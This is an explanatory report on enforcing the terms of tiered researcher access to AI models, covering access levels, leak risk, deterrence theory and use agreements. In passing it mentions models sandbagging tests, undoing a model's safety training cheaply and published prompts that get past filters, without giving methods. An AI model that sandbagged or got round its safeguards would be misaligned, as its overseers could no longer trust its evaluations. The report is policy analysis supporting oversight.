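# Enforcing the terms of tiered research access to AI models: logging, contractual sanctions and leak attribution

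## What researchers are granted and what they promise

Under tiered research access, the developer of an AI model gives vetted researchers deeper access to it than the public gets. Members of the public can type questions and read the answers, while an approved researcher may also get a version with fewer safeguards, a view of the model's internal calculations, or a copy of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. In return, the researcher, and usually their institution, signs a use agreement, a contract that sets out what they may do with the access and what happens if they breach it. Enforcement is everything the developer does to get them to keep those promises.

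By 2023 OpenAI and Google were withholding the weights of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so outsiders could use the models only through the companies' interfaces. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that some had dropped projects because they lacked a suitable model. To address this, they proposed that developers give the more sensitive kinds of access only to researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps under non-disclosure agreements, and limit access to what each project needs.

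### One team, four kinds of access

A professor and two doctoral students might study sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. They would start with ordinary queries, using an account on the developer's API, the interface through which their software sends prompts and gets text back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the team sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

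The obvious breaches are mundane, such as a student lending the account key to a friend in another lab or a team using its allowance on an unapproved side project. Distillation, in which someone collects the model's answers in bulk and trains a rival model on them, is more serious. In each case, the prompts run through the developer's computers, so the developer can record every prompt and close the account the same day, although the record won't show who was typing.

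Refusals soon hamper the team's work, because a model that declines to answer looks much like a model that can't. So the team asks for a helpful-only version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and for permission to switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because their categories are based on how far a researcher can see into a model, not how much harm its answers could do. In their own example of deliberate misuse, an evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack needs no access beyond a helpful-only model.

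The team could now exceed its approved purpose in a way that matters, or publish something it promised to hold back, such as a set of prompts that get past the filters. The developer still has its logs, but they are harder to interpret. A string of questions about breaking into a server would be a warning sign on a public account, but here it may be the experiment itself, and a reviewer can only tell by comparing the log with the approved project. The developer can still end the team's access by closing the account. It cannot recall a published prompt, but it can adjust its filters in response.

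Next the students want to know whether the model's internal state reveals an ability that its answers hide. They need activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt, and perhaps gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result. They may also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Charnock and colleagues distinguish two levels of such access. Grey-box access lets a researcher see some of the internal values and fine-tune the model on custom data. White-box access lets a researcher see and change all the internal values, and fine-tune the model towards any goal the researcher can define mathematically.

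The team does this work in a remote session, which is still hosted access because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The students could take files of activations, remove the hosted model's safety training and let an outsider use the result, or keep logging in after the project ends. To limit these risks, the developer can log each command, inspect files before they leave (an output check, also called an airlock), and delete the altered model together with the account.

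Some leaks would still pass an airlock. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities, the scores it assigns to possible next words. They warn that someone might be able to use activations and gradients to reconstruct internal parameters, or even the weights. A check for weight files would miss data from which someone could later work out the weights.

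Finally, the team asks for the weights themselves, and it has a decent reason. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that interpretability research, the study of how a model produces its behaviour, needs "full code access to the model in some complicated way". The developer sends a file, and the team promises to keep it on named machines, use it only for the approved study, pass it to nobody and delete it at the end. A student could break that promise within minutes by copying the file onto a private laptop, and the developer would not be alerted.

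Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do about misuse: monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate, and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A researcher's promise to leave the safeguards alone gives little protection by itself, since Toh and Jain point to an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, write that decision-makers lose sight of who uses a model and how once it is public and downloadable.

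Revoking access therefore means very different things along this path. The developer can shut off a hosted account, but once it has sent someone a file, it can only ask them to delete it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want developers to commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access for each group of users. They urge special caution with downloadable weights, and where the evidence about a group is unclear, they suggest a sustained trial on a closely monitored API. In the example, the developer would watch how the professor's team behaves on a hosted model before deciding whether to send it any files.

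### The four jobs of enforcement

A developer's measures against such breaches do four jobs, and it is easy to credit a measure with a job that it doesn't do.

*Preventing* means making a breach impossible or difficult, for instance with a remote session that has no export function. *Detecting* means finding out that a breach has happened, typically from an audit log, the record of who did what and when on a hosted system. *Attributing* means linking the breach to somebody. *Sanctioning* means penalizing them, for instance by withdrawing their access or claiming damages.

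Attribution needs more care than it usually gets, because a leak can be traced to an account, an institution or a person. Suppose a log shows that a professor's account downloaded restricted results. That identifies the account, and since the university signed the agreement, the developer may have enough to hold the university responsible. But if the professor's two students both know the password, the log doesn't show who used the account. The developer would need other evidence to bar the culprit and keep the rest of the team.

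Once researchers can download a model, the developer loses the technical means to prevent or detect a leak. It can choose recipients carefully beforehand, but it can't stop a student from copying the file to a USB stick, and it has no logs because the model runs on someone else's machine. The developer can still attribute a leak and impose sanctions if the leak comes to light some other way, such as when a stranger posts the file on a public site or a team member confesses. If each recipient's copy carried a different hidden mark, called a fingerprint, comparing the leaked file with the distributed copies may identify the team. If the student quietly gave the file to a single company, the developer has no leaked file to compare and nobody to punish. Toh and Jain observe that people repeatedly modify and re-upload public models and that attribution weakens at every step, so a leak also becomes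 harder to trace over time.

One partial remedy is for the developer to oblige the university to keep its own logs and open them to inspection, but detection then depends on the institution whose staff are under suspicion. Another is to require that the weights run only inside a secure enclave, a sealed hardware environment meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading its contents. For enforcement, this is closer to hosted access than to a download. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale, and they note that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

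### How large the leak risk is at each level

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Their three levels combine depth of access, the information evaluators receive and the time they get. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

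They are fairly relaxed about leaks. They accept that the risk grows with the depth of access and call white-box access the most dangerous of the three, but they describe leaks of proprietary information by third parties as unlikely. They also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. Their safeguards include API access or on-site work to keep the weights with the developer, accounts that expire automatically, audit trails, non-disclosure agreements and access to no more than the task requires. They borrow most of these from other industries, which is reasonable, but they don't report how often evaluators have leaked anything, so "unlikely" is a judgement.

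The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, took a more detailed approach in work funded by Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to build an access–risk matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary route to the harm, and an attacker would find the harm much more difficult to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The rows below matter most for the imagined team.

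| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

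Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest access overall, because it lets an adversary tamper with the model's behaviour directly. For leaks alone, permission to read is riskier, because a person who can read all the weights can in principle copy them, and a misconfigured storage folder can expose them by accident. Even plain queries rate "medium" for theft, because of distillation. They call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification. They also concede that some of the threats are hypothetical and that public disclosure of incidents remains limited, so the ratings are better evidence of specialists' concerns than of researchers' behaviour.

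Hurel and colleagues propose more specific controls than Charnock and colleagues do, and they assign each one to the developer or to both sides jointly. They list enclaves, environments without export, session logging, personnel screening and a contractual duty to destroy data as controls against theft. For access that outlasts its term, they list credentials that expire automatically and a termination checklist. Sorted by the four jobs, nearly all of these controls fall under prevention or detection. Hurel and colleagues offer very little for attribution. They suggest watermarks in a model's outputs, but a watermark may identify only the owner and not the recipient who leaked. Sanctions are almost absent. Hurel and colleagues name contract clauses but no penalty for breaking them, and Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements without discussing what should follow a breach.

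The access labels are also ambiguous. Hurel and colleagues reuse the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but include full access to the weights in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues never list the weights among the things an evaluator receives. Neither scheme has a separate level for downloaded copies. A contract that granted "AL3 access" would therefore leave open whether a copy may leave the developer's premises, and enforcement depends on that.

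In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may have changed in November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse models at OpenAI during training runs. Goodfire's work sounds like white-box access, but it is unclear whether the other three will have it, since an assessor given a checkpoint may only be able to send it prompts.

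The announcement drew complaints that the access was too narrow. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, while Transluce gets access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These terms prevent leaks in the simplest way, because an assessor can't leak what it never saw, but they also let OpenAI partly decide what its assessors can find.

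### What research-data schemes can and cannot show

AI developers have published few incident reports, so the better record comes from institutions that give researchers access to sensitive data. Statistical agencies, archives and health databases such as UK Biobank, which has had a breach, have been vetting researchers for longer and have documented more breaches. Access works in much the same way: researchers apply, have a project approved, sign an agreement, and then either use a hosted system or download what they need. The technical ideas also overlap. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by the organisation OpenMined under which an auditor writes code against mock parts of an AI system and then has it run remotely on the real one. A data scheme can do the same with synthetic records. The people are similar too. A doctoral student who shares a password to a health database would probably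 share one to a model, so the data schemes are good evidence about that sort of carelessness.

Precedents from research data access are weaker evidence on model theft. Leaked data harms the people described in it, who may be able to complain to a regulator and bring a legal claim. Leaked weights give a capability to whoever holds them, and any victims may have no connection with the research. Hurel and colleagues name states and commercial competitors as the main actors in model theft, and a researcher with access to a frontier model may be tempted by offers that few users of a household survey ever get.

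A leak of a few hundred medical records does damage, but a few hundred of a model's weights are useless to someone who wants to run it. Large transfers are easier for a host to notice, so a hosted model may in this respect be easier to guard than a hosted dataset. If a complete copy does leak, the harm lasts longer for medical data, because a patient's diagnosis stays sensitive for life, while a stolen model loses much of its value when better ones become freely available.

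## Deterrence in theory: detection, attribution and penalty

Where a developer can't prevent a breach, it has to rely on deterrence, which works if people who could commit one decide against it because they fear what would follow. The standard model of that decision is the economist Gary Becker's. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that people offend when they expect more utility from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Suppose Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, converted into money. An offender who escapes keeps Y, and one whom a court convicts has only Y − f, so

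expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. A higher p or a higher f lowers the result, and fewer people offend. For someone indifferent to risk, the sum reduces to comparing the gain, Y, with the expected punishment, p × f.

Becker looked for the policy with the lowest total cost to society, so he also counted the cost of enforcement. A fine costs society roughly nothing because somebody receives the money, while prison costs more than the prisoner loses because others pay for it. By this measure, contractual damages resemble a fine. Revoking access is closer to prison because it ends the researcher's project and deprives the developer of what it would have found.

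Becker's p is a single number. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a criminologist's review of the evidence, treats it as a chain of conditional probabilities: the chance that the police catch the offender, the chance of conviction once caught, and so on. For research access the chain is:

expected penalty = P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(sanctioned, if attributed) × cost to the offender

Suppose a developer notices 30% of breaches, links half of those to a person, and penalizes half of the people it identifies. The chance that a breach leads to a penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If the penalty would cost a researcher $100,000 in lost funding and wasted work, the expected penalty is $7,500. The penalty would deter a risk-neutral researcher only if it were more than 13 times what they stood to gain from the breach.

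Raising any one factor by a tenth raises the chance of a penalty by a tenth, but detection has the most room to improve. Catching every breach would raise the chance of a penalty to 25%, whereas perfect attribution or unfailing sanctions would raise it only to 15%.

The three factors also differ in how much they cost to raise. Detection is probably the most expensive, because someone who understands the project has to read the logs. Attribution costs less on a hosted system, where the developer can require personal accounts and issue each user a hardware key. Sanctioning is probably the cheapest, because the developer already knows who to penalize and only has to act. A rule that every attributed breach leads to at least a suspension would double the chance of a penalty without any new technology.

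In theory, an even cheaper option is to raise the penalty in the contract. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment, and deter just as many people while spending less on policing. At the extreme, it would catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly.

Becker saw a tendency of this sort in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Anglo-Saxon countries, and noted that judges and juries might offset it by being unwilling to convict. The staff who run an access programme might be equally reluctant to impose penalties. If a developer tripled the penalty and its staff then imposed it in 15% of attributed cases instead of 50%, the expected penalty would fall by a tenth.

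Accepting weaker proof would also raise the attribution figure, but it would mean punishing some innocent people. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should take the likelihood of this into account. Wrongful punishment is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because researchers are restrained by the difference between the penalty they expect if they breach the terms and the penalty they expect if they comply. A developer that bans a whole team whenever someone misuses a shared account raises both expected penalties.

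### Certainty against severity

Nagin's 2013 review of the research is usually cited for the view that certainty deters more than severity. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarizes it as showing that the chance of being caught is "vastly more" effective than even draconian punishment. Nagin later made the narrower claim that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of the legal consequences, and said that almost all the supporting evidence is about apprehension. Apprehension covers both detection and attribution in the adapted formula, since the police have to learn of a crime and also find the person.

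Most of the evidence suggests that harsher penalties add little deterrence. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent deterrent effect. A Florida study looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult courts take over and penalties jump, and found a change too small to distinguish from zero. Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the cost per crime avoided was very high.

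More policing, by contrast, tends to reduce crime. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. In Washington, D.C., crime around the Mall fell during terror alerts, when police presence reportedly rose by half.

There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to researchers. One is that, in Becker's model, raising the certainty of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage only if offenders like risk. If they dislike risk, raising severity deters more. A professor with tenure and a pension may well dislike risk, so a small chance of losing their career could deter them more than a near-certain reprimand.

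The studies also measure the effect of lengthening prison sentences that were already long, where Nagin thinks further increases add little deterrence. He does not conclude the same about short sentences, and penalties under use agreements start close to zero. The National Institute of Justice says severe penalties deter weakly partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. This is less of a problem with researchers, who sign an agreement that can state the penalties.

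Policing may also deter some types of offence more than others. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Copying a file onto a laptop seems closer to fraud than to robbery, because a visible patrol would rarely stop it.

Nagin distinguishes two roles of police. As *sentinels*, they deter crime by being present where it might happen. As *apprehension agents*, they find the culprit afterwards, and Nagin reports only limited evidence that this deters crime. In tiered research access, a notice telling users that someone reviews their session works like a sentinel, while a fingerprint hidden in model weights can help only after a leak.

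The best evidence that after-the-fact identification deters comes from Denmark's expansion of its DNA database. Anker, Doleac and Landersø's *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* found that registering an offender cut reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. It also estimated that a 1% higher probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. "Detection" in the paper is largely what this report calls attribution, because a DNA profile helps identify who committed a known crime but doesn't reveal crimes that nobody has noticed. The result is encouraging for model fingerprints, provided recipients know about them. However, private leaks of a model, unlike most burglaries, don't usually come to light by themselves.

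The remaining factor, which looked easiest to raise, is the chance of a sanction once the developer has a name. The National Institute of Justice says there is no evidence that a likelier conviction or prison term adds to deterrence. Nagin says the research does not cover policies that mandate prison after an arrest, which is a weaker claim and probably a fairer one. He also reports a relevant experiment, though he doesn't connect it to this question. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski tested ways of getting people to pay court-ordered fines and found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive. The courts already knew who these debtors were, so the threat changed their prospect of being sanctioned. A short, reliable suspension might work the same way.

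Nagin gives another reason why the certainty of being caught deters people. Much of the harm from an arrest is informal, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of standing, and it occurs whatever the sentence. This harm could be large for academics, whose careers depend on their reputations. But it depends on other people finding out, so a developer that settles breaches confidentially loses this deterrent.

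### Why weights are a hard case

For most offences, deterrence succeeds if it lowers the average. Halving the number of people who share passwords halves the harm, more or less. With downloadable weights the first full leak does most of the damage, because whoever receives the file can copy it without limit. What matters is the chance that at least one recipient leaks. If each of N recipients leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is

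1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.1% and N at 1,000, that comes to about 63%, even though 999 recipients in every 1,000 keep their promise.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A sanction that halved q from 0.1% to 0.05% would be very effective by the standards of the deterrence literature, but it would still leave a 39% chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer would need to cut q nearly twentyfold, to about one in 19,500.

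Keeping copies for longer increases the risk in the same way as adding recipients. If q is a yearly rate, 200 recipients who keep their copies for five years carry the same risk as 1,000 who keep theirs for one, so a deletion date that recipients actually observe reduces the risk considerably.

Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. One reckless team with a 10% chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 105 teams at 0.1%, so turning away that team does more than slightly deterring all the others. These figures assume that leaks are independent. If leaks cluster, for example because many labs use the same faulty storage software, the chance of at least one leak is lower for the same average q, but several copies escape together when it happens.

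### People whom a threat reaches poorly

In Becker's model, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty. Several kinds of researcher don't make this comparison, or would find the penalty too small to matter. A developer's natural response is to penalize the researcher's university or company as well, which makes up for the weak deterrent in some cases but not others.

A student who carelessly leaves a storage folder open to the internet does not decide to leak anything, so the threat of a penalty can work only earlier, when the student chooses how much care to take. In Shavell's (2005) accident model, people who can pay for all the harm they might cause take the right amount of care. But suppose an open folder has a one in 200 chance of causing a leak. With the earlier example's 7.5% chance of a $100,000 penalty for a leak, the expected penalty for leaving the folder open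 is only $37.50, which may not sway a student facing a deadline. A university with 400 such students would expect two leaks, enough to justify its attention. It can also buy encrypted storage and make the safe setting the default, which individual students cannot do. For carelessness, a sanction on the institution is therefore more effective than one on the individual.

Attribution can fail when someone uses borrowed credentials, and the borrower may never have signed an agreement. Penalizing the lender should discourage lending, although it does nothing about stolen passwords. If the borrower works at the same university, sanctioning the university helps, because the university can discipline its own staff and students without relying on the developer's contract. This does not work if the borrower is a friend at another lab, because that lab has promised the developer nothing.

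A violator's lack of assets can limit the last factor, the cost. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court finds they owe. A student with $5,000 in savings and a 7.5% chance of a penalty faces an expected loss of $375, whether the contract sets damages at $1 million or $10 million. In Shavell's 2005 model, people in this position engage too often in risky activities. Revocation of access or expulsion can still harm the student's career, which a court can't take to pay a judgment.

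A university has far more money than a student, so making it liable restores most of the missing deterrent for ordinary breaches. For a leaked frontier model, the harm might exceed what even the university could pay, which would weaken the deterrent again. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines two remedies, admitting only parties with enough assets and requiring parties to insure. Both may improve people's decisions, but they can also shut out parties with few assets. Here that would mean independent researchers and small institutes, some of whom would have been careful.

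Researchers beyond the courts' reach are unlikely to have to pay damages, even if they have the money. A visiting researcher, for example, may go home to a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. If the host university is within reach, penalizing it works fairly well and gives it a reason to close the visitor's account the day they leave. If the institution is abroad too, the threat of damages deters neither the researcher nor the institution, and a government that wanted the model might reward the institution for the leak. Revoking a hosted account works in any country. If researchers would download the model instead, the developer would do better to rely on choosing recipients well, or not to send the file.

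The hardest person to deter is someone who leaks on principle, perhaps because they think powerful models should be public or because they have found a danger that the agreement stops them from publishing. Becker's model covers this person, since he defines the gain from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", but it offers a developer no obvious way to deter them. If the moral gain is large enough, no penalty in a research contract outweighs it. Some of these leakers sign their names, so even perfect attribution would not deter them, and a public punishment may even help their cause.

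A sanction on the institution has some deterrent effect if the leaker cares about colleagues who would lose their access, but someone willing to give up a career may accept that too. Reducing the gain from leaking looks more promising. An agreement that lets researchers report dangers to a regulator removes one reason to leak, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to secrecy itself.

In all these cases, a heavy penalty on an institution gives it a reason to hide breaches. When weights sit on a university's machines, the university is often the only party able to notice a breach, so a heavier penalty also lowers the chance that the developer learns of one, possibly by enough to weaken deterrence overall. A developer can limit this effect by penalizing a university far less for a breach it reports than for one it hides.

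### Counting breaches that did not happen

Whether any of this deters researchers is hard to observe, because a successful threat leaves no trace. What a host can count is

recorded breaches = true breaches × detection rate

Ten recorded breaches could be all that occurred, or 5% of 200. Comparisons between years are also unreliable if enforcement has changed. Suppose a host has 100 breaches a year and detects 10% of them, then introduces better logging, which deters some users and catches more of the remaining breaches. If actual breaches fall to 60 and detection rises to 40%, recorded breaches rise from 10 to 24, and the host's annual report makes compliance look worse even though it has improved.

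Something similar happened with DNA databases in the United States. Doleac (2012) found that larger databases reduced crime rates, but that violent offenders with a stored profile were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without one. The police were catching more of those who reoffended. She also found that the chance of an arrest for a new crime fell as databases grew, probably because the offenders who were easiest to identify had stopped offending. Similarly, a fingerprinting scheme that deterred everyone except those able to remove the marks would trace hardly any of the remaining leaks. Nagin points out more generally that arrests per reported crime are a poor measure of the risk offenders perceive, because they leave out the opportunities that people considered and passed up.

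For ordinary crime, researchers can get round this by asking victims. *Building Better Compliance*, a law-review article, points out that the US government regularly surveys households about crimes against them, but nobody collects comparable data on whether companies comply with the law. Such data is also missing for research access, and the problem is worse for model weights because households wouldn't know that somebody had copied a model.

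A host can estimate its detection rate by having its own staff commit mock breaches and counting how many the reviewers catch. Catching 15 out of 50 would suggest a rate of 30%, at least for the kinds of breach the staff thought of. The host can also compare two independent searches. If log reviewers find 20 breaches and outside auditors find 15, with six on both lists, the reviewers caught six of the auditors' 15, or 40%, so the true total is around 50. That total would be too low if some breaches are hard for both groups to find.

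Even a real fall in breaches can have causes other than deterrence. A host can prevent breaches by removing the export button, or reduce them by banning its worst users, even if nobody else is deterred. Nagin criticizes much of the older prison research for confusing the effect of removing offenders, called incapacitation, with deterrence. He also warns that crime and punishment influence each other. Likewise, hosts tend to tighten their rules after a scandal, so the strictest schemes may have the worst histories. The cleanest test would randomly assign monitoring or warnings to some users and compare them with the rest. Researchers have run roughly similar trials on other groups.

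A spotless record is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a rule for complications they have never seen. If none has occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05, where q is the risk at which n cases would have only a 5% chance of passing without a complication.

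Sixty research teams without a leak are therefore compatible with a leak rate as high as 5%, and 1,000 teams with a rate as high as 0.3%. At 0.3%, the next 1,000 teams would have a 95% chance of at least one leak. The rule also assumes that the host would have noticed any leak. If it notices only 30% of them, the limit for 1,000 teams rises to about 1%. The cases must also be independent, so ten students who share one badly configured server count as far fewer than ten cases. A developer would need about 58,000 recipients and no leaks to show from a clean record alone that the leak rate is as low as one in 19,500, the rate at which 1,000 recipients would have a 5% chance of at least one leak.

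## Use agreements and the law behind their penalties

In most research access schemes, the use agreement sets the penalty in Becker's formula. A developer can punish a breach only as far as the agreement or the general law allows, and many agreements allow little more than ending access.

### What five agreements allow

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which are four bullet points long, were written for safety researchers who wanted to study o3-mini and other models before release. Researchers may use the access only for safety research, and may not share it, distil the models, try to extract OpenAI's technology or train another model on the outputs. The ban on training also rules out legitimate work, such as teaching a small classifier to recognize deceptive answers. OpenAI may review prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and may end access without notice. The terms supplement OpenAI's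 general Business Terms but add no financial penalty, no ban on future applications and no duty for the researcher's employer.

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Researchers can apply to download its weights for non-commercial use through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form. Under the form's terms, Google grants access at its sole discretion, and only people who received the weights directly from Google may use them. Universities, non-profits and government bodies qualify, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Applicants must also say whether they will give colleagues access, for instance on a shared computing cluster, and Boston University tells its researchers to answer no. Each researcher there therefore has to apply separately, which puts more copies into circulation but gives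 Google a named recipient for each copy.

Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which govern a related model for DNA, require users to confirm that the information in their application is accurate and that no export control or sanctions programme bars them. An applicant who lies about either breaches the terms from the first day, so Google can act without waiting for a leak.

In February 2023, Meta licensed the original LLaMA model's weights to approved applicants for non-commercial research and barred them from transferring the licence. Someone leaked the weights within about a week.

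Health data schemes require more of researchers. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) governs research on the health and genetic data of 500,000 volunteers, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a Data Use Certification from anyone who wants restricted genomic data.

| | OpenAI: early access | Google DeepMind: AlphaFold 3 weights | Meta: LLaMA weights (2023) | UK Biobank: health data | NIH: genomic data |
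|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety research | Non-commercial use | Non-commercial research | One approved project | One approved project |
| Sharing | Banned | Each user must get the file from Google | Licence not transferable | Banned outside the institution, its affiliates and its data processors | Approved users only; other institutions apply separately |
| Monitoring | OpenAI may review prompts and answers | Google can't see what a recipient does with a copy | Meta couldn't see what a recipient did with a copy | Annual report; audit after a suspected incident | Annual report; prompt notice of incidents |
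| When access ends | OpenAI closes the account | The recipient still has the file | The recipient still had the file | Institution destroys the data and confirms it in writing | Institution destroys the data and confirms it |
| Penalty beyond lost access | None added | None on the request form | No fixed sum | Ban on the whole institution, notice to funders, uncapped damages | Possible action on an NIH grant |
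| Who agrees | Researcher | Applicant | Applicant | Institution; lead researcher confirms having read it | Lead researcher and an authorized official of the institution |

Only the two data schemes clearly impose penalties beyond loss of access, and UK Biobank's are the more severe. If an institution commits a serious breach, UK Biobank may bar all of the institution's researchers indefinitely, including those on unrelated projects, and may inform funders and regulators. Nagin's point about informal punishment applies here, because a professor whose funder hears about a breach suffers a loss without a court having to calculate it.

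The institution is the contracting party and is responsible for everything its researchers do with the data. Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012), the lead researcher was also a party, but since then lead researchers have only had to sign a statement that they have read and understood the terms. UK Biobank can therefore sue the institution for breach of contract, but not its researchers. The applicant is not responsible for collaborating institutions, which sign their own agreements with UK Biobank containing the same ban on sharing.

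For most breaches, the institution owes at most what it paid for access, typically a few thousand pounds. This cap does not apply if the institution shares the data with outsiders, tries to identify a participant or causes a security incident. If its annual report is late, the institution cannot download data until the report arrives.

Under the 2022 wording of its agreement, UK Biobank may audit an institution only if it reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred, and no more than once a year. UK Biobank pays for the audit unless the auditors find a material failing. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which followed the discovery of participants' data for sale online, recommends auditing whether finished projects have deleted their copies and assumes that the agreement allows this. That seems doubtful under the 2022 wording, at least for projects that are not under suspicion.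 The committee also recommended a review of "more extensive sanctions" on researchers.

### What a court would award

If a university refused to pay, UK Biobank would first have to go through talks between representatives, then talks between senior officers, then mediation. Under the agreement's timetable, these steps could take about ten weeks, after which either side could go to an English court.

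The agreement makes an exception for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, and UK Biobank can seek an urgent one at any point. Judges in both England and the United States usually ask whether money would be an adequate remedy. Someone about to lose control of confidential data has a good argument that it would not, so an injunction suits a case where a student has copied a file but not yet posted it. An order against the student achieves much less once strangers have the file.

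Damages are harder to win because courts award them to compensate the claimant, not to punish the defendant, so the claimant has to prove what it lost. A data scheme can at least document what it spent on its response. Writing to 500,000 participants at £1 a letter, for example, would cost £500,000, before any fees for lawyers or investigators. An AI developer whose weights leaked might have spent very little. It could claim lost sales, but these could be small if it had been giving the weights away to academics or had already released a better model. The worst harm might fall on victims of a cyberattack that used the model, and the developer can't claim their losses.

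Under English law, a judge can award a developer the fee that the parties would reasonably have agreed for permission to do what the defendant did, if the breach deprived the developer of a valuable asset. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018) that some breaches, including breaches of a duty of confidence, cause such a loss. For a frontier model the fee could be large, but experts would have to argue over the price of something that no developer sells.

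A simpler solution is liquidated damages, a sum the contract fixes in advance. The developer would then have to prove the breach but not the loss. Even UK Biobank's agreement, the toughest of the five, fixes no such sum.

Courts limit what a developer could write into the clause. In the leading English case, *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced an older test of whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. A clause is now an unenforceable penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed. In a companion case, the judges upheld an £85 parking charge on a driver who had overstayed a free two-hour limit by almost an hour. The car park's operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in deterring drivers from occupying spaces for too long.

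An AI developer has a legitimate interest in keeping its weights from spreading, so a court might well uphold a £500,000 charge for giving them to an outsider, but it would not uphold the same charge for a late report. The judges said that courts should be slow to interfere with a clause agreed between two well-advised parties of similar bargaining power. UK Biobank describes its terms as non-negotiable, so if it added such a charge, a university would have a somewhat better chance of challenging it successfully.

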